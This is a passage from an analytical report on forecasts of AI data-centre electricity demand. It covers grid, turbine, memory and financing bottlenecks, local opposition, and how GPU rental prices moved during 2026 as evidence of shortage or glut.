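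For the United States, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 194 GW of data-centre capacity by 2035. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030. *Alarm check* (2026), by the American policy group the Climate Leadership Council, forecasts that their electricity use will rise by 752 TWh between 2022 and 2050. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each forecaster counts.

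| Forecast | Figure | What it starts from | Limits on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, world, 2030 | 950 TWh | Expected server shipments | Chips, equipment, grid connections |
| Smith and colleagues, US, 2030 | 649 TWh | Expected chip and server shipments | Chips only |
| BloombergNEF, US, 2035 | 194 GW | Announced projects | Energy and building times |
| BloombergNEF chip scenario, US additions, 2023–2033 | 207 GW | Expected sales of AI chips | None beyond chip sales |
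| Climate Leadership Council, US additions, 2022–2050 | 752 TWh | Government projections to 2028, then an adoption curve | None stated; assumes saturation |

Like Masanet's team, the IEA and Berkeley Lab estimate electricity use from counts of equipment, but for future years they use expected shipments. The IEA's 2025 report put American data-centre use in 2030 at about 430 TWh, a third less than Berkeley Lab's central figure and below even its lowest case of 521 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. They do not account for possible shortages of grid power, and assume that every custom AI chip made for companies such as Google and Amazon goes to an American data centre, although some of Google's are in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

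Chip shipments are also hard to predict. Smith and colleagues found that one market research firm had cut its forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half while raising its forecast of revenue, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Electricity use also depends on how busy the servers are and how much power they draw when idle. With the same number of servers, American use in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh if AI servers answering requests are busy 30 per cent of the time rather than 20 and draw more power when idle.

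BloombergNEF's main American forecast starts from the projects that developers have announced, then allows for limited energy and construction times. Its chip scenario ignores those limits. By 2033 the two differ by 63 GW, the firm's estimate of the electricity demand from chips that could not be powered if sales went as expected. The firm thinks buyers might order fewer chips, install more abroad or use them to replace older ones.

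Developers have announced data centres faster than anyone can check the plans. In April 2025, BloombergNEF forecast 78 GW of American data centres in 2035. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reports that BloombergNEF raised the figure to 106 GW that December, after developers announced about 140 more projects. BloombergNEF raised it again to 194 GW in July 2026, after announced capacity had grown by another 101 GW. Companies that have never built a data centre are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects.

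BloombergNEF's earlier forecasts were too low, though. American data centres had more than 47 GW of capacity installed at the end of 2025, 16 per cent more than the firm had predicted, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). Berkeley Lab's forecasts have moved much less. Its central figure for 2028 is now 464 TWh, near the middle of its 2024 range of 325 to 580 TWh.

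The two sets of American forecasts are closer than they look, because BloombergNEF's 194 GW is installed capacity rather than average use. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of capacity in 2030, which could use 1,034 TWh if it ran at full power all year. But TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that the firm expects data centres to use 12 per cent of American electricity in 2030 and 20 per cent in 2035. Smith and colleagues expect almost the same share for 2030, 11.8 per cent.

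The world forecast has also risen quickly. In July, TechSpot gave a figure of up to 1,935 TWh for 2035, and BloombergNEF's November figure is 22 per cent higher. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that developers plan much of the growth in the United States and Europe, where grid limits are already delaying projects. The forecast therefore depends on those limits easing or developers building their own gas-fired plants.

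The Climate Leadership Council is unusual in assuming that growth levels off. Its forecast implies that American data centres will use roughly 900 TWh in 2050. If use kept growing at the 21 per cent a year that Smith and colleagues expect, it would pass that amount in about 2032. The council chose a curve that flattens rather than estimating the flattening from data, so its forecast isn't evidence that demand will level off.

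### One project, several requests

Utilities make their own forecasts, based partly on requests to connect new customers. An official of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" the same project in neighbouring areas to find out who can connect them first.

Suppose a developer plans one 1 GW data centre and applies to four utilities for power. Each adds 1 GW to its forecast because it would have to supply the data centre if the developer chose its area. A planner who adds up the four forecasts therefore counts the project as 4 GW. The total would be correct if each utility counted only a quarter of the project, but a utility often doesn't know where else the developer has applied.

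The building will also draw less than 1 GW, since Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use about half the capacity of their grid connections on average. The project counted as 4 GW in the combined forecast would then draw about 0.5 GW.

In Texas, requests for power from large customers rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, more than two and a half times the state's record peak demand. About three-quarters of the 2024 total came from data centres. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of such projects may be built, and nobody has a good count of how many requests are duplicates.

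Many developers drop their requests for power when they have to pay to keep them. The utility AEP, which serves 11 states, introduced a data-centre tariff in Ohio that commits customers to paying for most of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. Requests there fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, quoted in S&P Global (2025), said the tariff was "culling duplicative or speculative requests". Some of the developers who left may have had real projects but couldn't afford the commitment, so the fall isn't an exact measure of duplication. AEP bases its own forecast on signed agreements.

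Chip supply provides another check on demand forecasts. The consultancy London Economics International examined how many chips American data centres would need to use as much power as forecast for 2030. According to Utility Dive, it found that the United States would need 90 per cent of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic". Forecasts based on chip shipments avoid counting a project twice, because each chip can be installed in only one place, but they can still be wrong about how many chips companies will buy.

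### AI in a model of the whole energy system

Most of these forecasts stop within ten years. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a workshop paper, looks further ahead by adding AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which economists and climate scientists use to simulate energy supply, prices and emissions over many decades. The calculation for AI is

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where E is electricity use in year t, S is the number of computing operations that the economy demands and γ is the electricity needed for each operation, including cooling and other overheads. The model calculates S from national income and the price of computing.

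In the baseline, which keeps γ fixed, American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. The researchers changed one assumption at a time to see which mattered most.

| Assumption | Values tried | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity | 0.2 to 1.2 (baseline 0.7) | within 5% either way |
| Income elasticity | 1.6 to 3.5 (baseline 2.5) | −56% to +146% |

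Income elasticity is the percentage rise in demand for each one per cent rise in income. The paper concludes that income drives long-run demand and prices have little effect on it, so a tax on electricity, for example, would do little to restrain AI.

Efficiency also makes a large difference. If computing performance doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity use falls to levels that the researchers consider implausibly low. With slower gains of about 11 per cent a year, electricity use still falls below the baseline, but income growth can outweigh these gains at much lower income elasticities.

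These results follow largely from the researchers' assumptions. They took the elasticities from studies of internet services and similar industries, since nobody has measured them for AI over decades. The income result is close to simple arithmetic. If income grows 2.5-fold, raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 multiplies demand by 2.5, and lowering it to 1.6 cuts demand by 56 per cent.

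Price has a weak effect for a similar reason. A price elasticity affects demand only when the price changes, and with γ fixed, little in the model makes computing cheaper. Even in the scenarios with better efficiency, the paper gives only one figure for the cost of chips, buildings and staff, so efficiency gains save on electricity and little else. In practice, most of AI's efficiency gains have also reduced the number of chips needed for each task. The paper is therefore a fair guide to the effects of expensive electricity, but not to how buyers respond when computing itself becomes much cheaper.

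Income cannot explain the present growth either. If income rises by 2.5 per cent in a year, an income elasticity of 3.5 gives a 9 per cent rise in demand. The elasticity would have to be about 8 to match the 22 per cent growth that Berkeley Lab estimates for American data centres in 2025. New capabilities are a more likely cause, but the model has no separate term for them.

AI also changes energy use outside data centres. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that full adoption in American workplaces would raise their energy use by the equivalent of about 630 TWh a year, with a range of about 150 to 1,200 TWh. This counts gas, petrol and other fuels as well as electricity. Commercial buildings would use slightly less energy, but factories and freight would use more because lower costs would lead them to produce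 and carry more. The paper bases its estimates of this rebound on other technologies, because no estimates yet exist for AI in these industries.

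## What holds growth back now, and whether new capacity finds buyers

A large AI data centre needs a building, electricity, chips, memory and money. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so growth depends on whichever is scarcest. In early 2026, companies struggled to rent AI chips at any price. By late November, some servers had no buyers, while developers still faced waits of several years for power.

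### Why the grid is slower than the data centre

According to the IEA's 2025 report on AI, a data centre can be working within two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. The IEA has since used satellite images to track "AI factories", advanced data centres designed for AI, and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to doubling in less than a year.

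A data centre has one owner, who buys the land, repeats a standard design and can pay extra for speed. A transmission line crosses land with many owners and needs permits from several authorities, and a regulator has to decide which customers will pay for it. Engineers also have to check each new connection by simulating the network with the data centre drawing full power at the busiest hour, then again with a line or power station out of service. If a cable would overload, somebody has to pay for a bigger one. The results depend on which other projects are connecting, so when one near the front of the queue withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

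In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, was telling developers of large data centres to expect waits of up to seven years to connect to the grid. Developers of power stations also face long waits. Berkeley Lab found that the developer of the typical American plant completed in 2023 had applied for a connection nearly five years earlier.

Every large data centre and every new substation also needs transformers to lower the voltage of the electricity it receives. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in mid-2025. Manufacturers build each one to the buyer's design, with a lot of skilled handwork, so they can't raise output quickly.

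Grid operators can connect some data centres sooner, without waiting for a new line, if the owners agree to use less grid power when existing lines are full. Most lines are full for only a few hours a year, and a data centre can keep working through those hours on batteries or its own generators. The IEA recommends that operators explore these "non-firm" connections. It thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

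### Gas turbines and on-site power

Many American developers plan to avoid the queue by building gas-fired power stations beside their data centres. But they then have to wait for turbines, as worldwide orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the large turbines, said in December that it expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, and to be making 20 GW a year by mid-2026. At that rate, filling those orders and reservations would take about four years.

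On-site plants also need spare turbines. The IEA finds that developers have to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. If a data centre needs ten generators running at once, and each works 95 per cent of the time and fails independently, installing only ten would meet its full demand about 60 per cent of the time.

| Generators installed | Spare capacity | Time with fewer than ten running |
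|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 146 days a year |
| 13 | 30% | 27 hours a year |
| 15 | 50% | 28 minutes a year |
| 17 | 70% | 20 seconds a year |

A grid needs proportionately less spare capacity than an on-site plant because its thousands of customers rarely all need full power at once. Powering a data centre on site therefore takes more turbines, which makes the turbine queue longer. The owner also needs batteries, because the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, far faster than a turbine can adjust.

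The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. By early 2026, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the projects it tracked. The agency doubts that on-site gas is necessarily quicker, and says developers still prefer to connect most data centres to the grid.

### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data travels a shorter distance. The IEA expects it to be in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Three companies make nearly all of it, and they also make the ordinary memory used in servers, phones and laptops. When they move production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary memory becomes scarce.

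SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were about four and five times higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. Some companies that rent out AI chips then delayed or abandoned purchases, which reduced the supply of computing just as demand was rising. The memory shortage kept other equipment out of use even though there were enough customers.

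### Why these limits affect speed

A shortage of turbines limits how much capacity the world can add each year, but not the eventual total. Factories that make 20 GW of turbines a year can supply 200 GW in ten years, nearly four times the average draw of all data centres in 2025. Full order books and high prices also fund more factories, and GE Vernova planned to be making 24 GW a year by 2028. The same is true of transformers, memory and transmission lines. The IEA thinks that bottlenecks make very rapid growth less likely in the next few years, but that investment in removing them could allow higher growth after 2030.

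Manufacturers may expand too little. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious because their orders collapsed after the American power-station boom around 2000. A long delay could also reduce how much electricity AI eventually uses, if AI became more efficient or customers lost interest in the meantime. But we can't infer from a four-year wait for a turbine how much electricity AI companies will want in 2040.

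### Money

The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, the four plan to spend up to $740 billion.

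In October, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At that price, the $740 billion would pay for about 15 GW if all of it were spent on such sites. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies that data centres' average draw will grow by about 11 GW a year, so the money is roughly enough for that growth.

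The IEA says that data-centre investment has become too large for technology companies' own balance sheets and will need large amounts of outside finance. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more cash than their operations brought in.

Smaller companies depend on lenders from the start. CoreWeave is the best known of the "neoclouds", which buy AI chips and rent them out. It pays about 7 per cent interest on most of its debt because customers with top credit ratings have signed contracts for the computing. Investors in its ordinary bonds, which have no such backing, now want 15 to 16 per cent, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

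The interest rate could decide whether a data centre gets built. Huang estimates that a site costs $50 million per megawatt. If its owner borrowed the whole amount and repaid it over five years, the payments would be $12.2 million a year per megawatt at 7 per cent interest and $14.9 million at 15 per cent, or 22 per cent more. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about $0.6 million a year.

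Finance is a different kind of bottleneck from turbine supply. Investors charge more when they doubt that customers will pay, so expensive loans can be an early sign that demand is limited. Investors can also be wrong, as they were after DeepSeek's release in January 2025.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures to restrict them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

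These votes took place where opposition was already strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they aren't a fair sample of American opinion. A developer who loses in one town can try another, so for now local opposition mainly adds delay and expense. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects it to make AI more costly to provide. But unlike a shortage of transformers, a lack of consent can't be fixed by building a new factory. If whole states or countries refused new data centres, opposition would limit how much developers could build there.

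Electricity bills are a more widespread grievance because a data centre can raise bills for people who live far from it. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which the owners of power stations offer to have capacity available in a future year. It buys enough to meet the highest demand it forecasts. If PJM expects more data centres, it has to buy more capacity, which can raise the price for every customer even if the data centres never open.

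PJM's next capacity auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December. Eight public bodies that represent consumers asked for a delay because they distrusted the data-centre forecasts behind it and feared those forecasts could add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused on 25 November, and two days later the eight bodies took their request to the federal energy regulator, according to Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026).

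Where a grid has power stations and lines to spare, a new data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs. But the IEA warns that data centres are so large and appear so quickly that the places that host them are likely to need new power stations and lines.

### GPU rents up to October 2026

If buyers would rent any amount of new computing, companies could install more chips without lowering rents. Rental prices for AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs), provide a direct test. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives price ranges for one-year H100 contracts, based on a survey of companies that rent and supply chips.

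| Period | Rent per H100 per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the range of rents fell by 13 per cent between early 2025 and that October. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, so new supply was still finding users, but at lower prices. Nvidia had begun selling its Blackwell chips, which do more work for the money, so older chips had to become cheaper to compete. Owners were also competing hard to keep their chips busy.

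Rents then rose by almost 40 per cent in five months, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. Chips usually get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so this rise for the H100, introduced in 2022, is strong evidence of a shortage. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, and high memory prices, which had held back new servers.

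SemiAnalysis also argued that if AI tools repay their cost five or ten times over, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Its staff use a lot of AI, and it helps to arrange chip rentals, so it may have generalised too readily from its own circle. But its forecast that rents were more likely to rise than fall proved right for the next six months. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reported that the neocloud Nebius had announced its second price rise in three months, effective 1 October.

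List prices are a poor measure of these changes. In mid-October, neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Providers seldom change the price of chips rented by the hour, so SemiAnalysis considers the share of those chips in use a better guide to short-term demand than their price.

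### The reported glut of November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, according to 财联社's summary of the report, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, said his latest three-to-five-year contracts cost 20 per cent less than the October average.

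SpaceX, which now rents out AI chips on a large scale, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices were still rising for the large clusters that companies use to train models. SpaceX has chips to rent, so his claim needs support from other sources.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic wouldn't renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips (Parekh 2026, *AI*). SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate at the time. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, so these 50,000 are about 0.3 per cent of one year's supply. Ending the lease doesn't by itself show that Anthropic needs less computing, because companies also give up old chips when they get better ones.

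Prices for short rentals had also begun to fall. The prices below for about 23 November come from Ornn, a company that tracks completed deals, as reported in SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). Those for 28 November come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips.

| Chip | Fall from autumn peak | Rent about 23 November | Rent on 28 November |
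|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 24% | $10.87 | $10.85 |
| B200 | 9% | $9.07 | $9.52 |
| H200 | 16% | $6.53 | $6.88 |

Rents for two of the three chips seem to have recovered a little within days, though the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable. EconoTimes also found that the H100's rent had risen 2 per cent that week, to $2.95. Even after its fall, the B200 cost 48 per cent more to rent than in late August, so short-term rents had lost only part of their earlier gains.

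On 3 December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some start-ups appeared to have rented too much. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, summarises brokers' accounts of this small but growing resale market. One well-known start-up was subletting spare chips even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from AI. Developers also pay for servers that sit idle between training runs, and subletting them recovers some of the money. But companies were also subletting chips in March, at the height of the shortage, so the practice doesn't prove there is a glut.

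### How far rents are above cost

Falling rents matter most when they approach what the computing costs to supply. Cape Fear Advisors compared what owners earn from a megawatt of AI computing under contracts of different lengths. SemiAnalysis estimates that a megawatt runs about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, another Blackwell model, so those earnings can be roughly converted to hourly rents per chip.

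| Length of contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Equivalent rent per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| Building cost, spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

Customers pay much more to avoid a long commitment. Part of the price gap also comes from timing, since Microsoft's five-year deal with the neocloud IREN, the cheapest in the table, dates from November 2025, when rents were near their lowest. Short rentals bring in about four times the building cost, so they would still be very profitable if rents fell by half.

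Prices on longer contracts have much less room to fall before owners lose money. If the price of a three-year contract worth $20 million per megawatt fell by 30 to 40 per cent, the contract would bring in $12 million to $14 million. Loan payments on a new site were $12.2 million at 7 per cent interest and $14.9 million at 15 per cent, before electricity and staff. An owner with cheap loans might just break even, while one with expensive loans would lose money. Owners could recover some of the cost later, because buildings last more than five years and old chips can still earn rent. Even so, a fall of that size would remove most of the reason to build another data centre without a signed contract.

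### Shortage, mismatch or too high a price

The high price of short rentals supports the view that computing is still scarce, because renters wouldn't pay $9.50 an hour for a chip that costs $2 or $3 to provide if plenty were available. The drop in longer contracts suggests that renters expect the shortage to ease. A company signing for three years cares mostly about what computing will cost in 2027 and beyond, and has little reason to lock in a price it expects to fall.

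Other evidence suggests a temporary mismatch between the chips available and the customers able to use them. In November the US government stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and suppliers began redirecting chips to the United States. The Chinese companies still wanted the chips but could no longer buy them, so other customers had to find a use for them at short notice. SpaceX had a separate reason to cut prices quickly, because most of its leases are short and it will receive many new chips in 2027.

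The Information also blamed more expensive financing and delays in data-centre construction for weaker demand for Nvidia's chips. Delays can explain why a company orders fewer chips, since it has nowhere to run them. But they should raise the rent of chips already running in a building with power. Servers can go unsold while there is a shortage of places to run them, and the surplus would then be a poor measure of how much computing people want.

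The more pessimistic explanation is that customers want this much computing only at prices that don't cover its cost. Phillips points out that rents have risen in 2026 while token prices have fallen, and spending on AI has slowed sharply even as use has surged. He concludes that AI companies are selling below cost by a growing margin.

Diverging prices don't prove this, because a token can cost less to produce even when chip rents rise, if each chip produces enough extra tokens per hour. But between late August and late November, according to Parekh, B200 rents rose by 48 per cent while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent. To keep the same margin, Anthropic would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip per hour. At a tenfold improvement per year, efficiency would have risen only 1.8-fold in those three months. Anthropic doesn't rent all its chips at the current market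 price, so its costs probably rose less. Still, some of the demand for chips in 2026 may have depended on AI companies accepting lower profits or larger losses to win customers.

A temporary mismatch best explains the fall in November. Buyers had been paying several times what computing costs to provide, which they wouldn't have done if demand had run out, and the fall began soon after an abrupt change in the law. The harder test comes in 2027, when JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to reach 23.3 million, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Ignoring chips shipped before 2025, that would increase the number in the world by 88 per cent within a year. If the elasticity of demand were one and buyers wanted no more at each price than before, rents would have to fall by 47 per cent for all the chips to be rented. Counting older chips would make the fall smaller, but allowing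 for the greater computing power of each new chip would make it larger.

There may not be enough power for all 23.3 million chips. Even if each used only one kilowatt, including the rest of the server, together they would need about 23 GW. That is twice the yearly growth in average power draw that the IEA's projection implies. Many of the chips would have to replace older ones, run below full load or sit in storage.

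### What would show that demand had run out

An idle chip is weak evidence that demand has been met. Its owner may be holding out for a higher rent, or a tenant may be paying for it between training runs. If power is scarce, an owner may switch off old chips to run better ones on the same connection. Thousands of idle H100s would then be a sign of too little electricity rather than too few customers. Idle chips would show that supply had outgrown demand only if they stayed idle in buildings with spare power, even after their owners had cut the rent close to the cost of running them.

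That cost is very low. At the electricity price Epoch AI uses, powering a Blackwell chip and its share of the server and cooling costs about 17 cents an hour. Staff and repairs add to this, but rents are around $10 an hour, so no owner would switch off a chip to save electricity. A fall in rents like November's therefore does little to reduce electricity use at first, and may increase it if customers keep the chips busier.

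If rents settled between running cost and full cost, existing chips would keep running but companies would stop adding more. Electricity use would level off within a few years as companies finished the sites already under construction. It could rise again if chips became cheaper or customers found new uses for them. Rents below running cost would affect electricity use sooner, because owners would lose money every hour their machines ran and would start switching them off. Such low rents would also be much better evidence of saturation, since buyers would be turning down computing that cost almost nothing beyond its electricity.

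Cancelled power contracts are better evidence of what companies expect several years ahead, because a developer who gives up a place in a seven-year queue can't easily get it back. But the developer might have cancelled because of a lost loan, a local vote or a better site. In March 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned plans for data centres in the United States and Europe that would have used about 2 GW. Many investors took this as a sign of oversupply, although the analysts also found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. If companies gave up power they had already reserved and nobody else wanted it, that would be much stronger evidence that they expected demand to stop growing.
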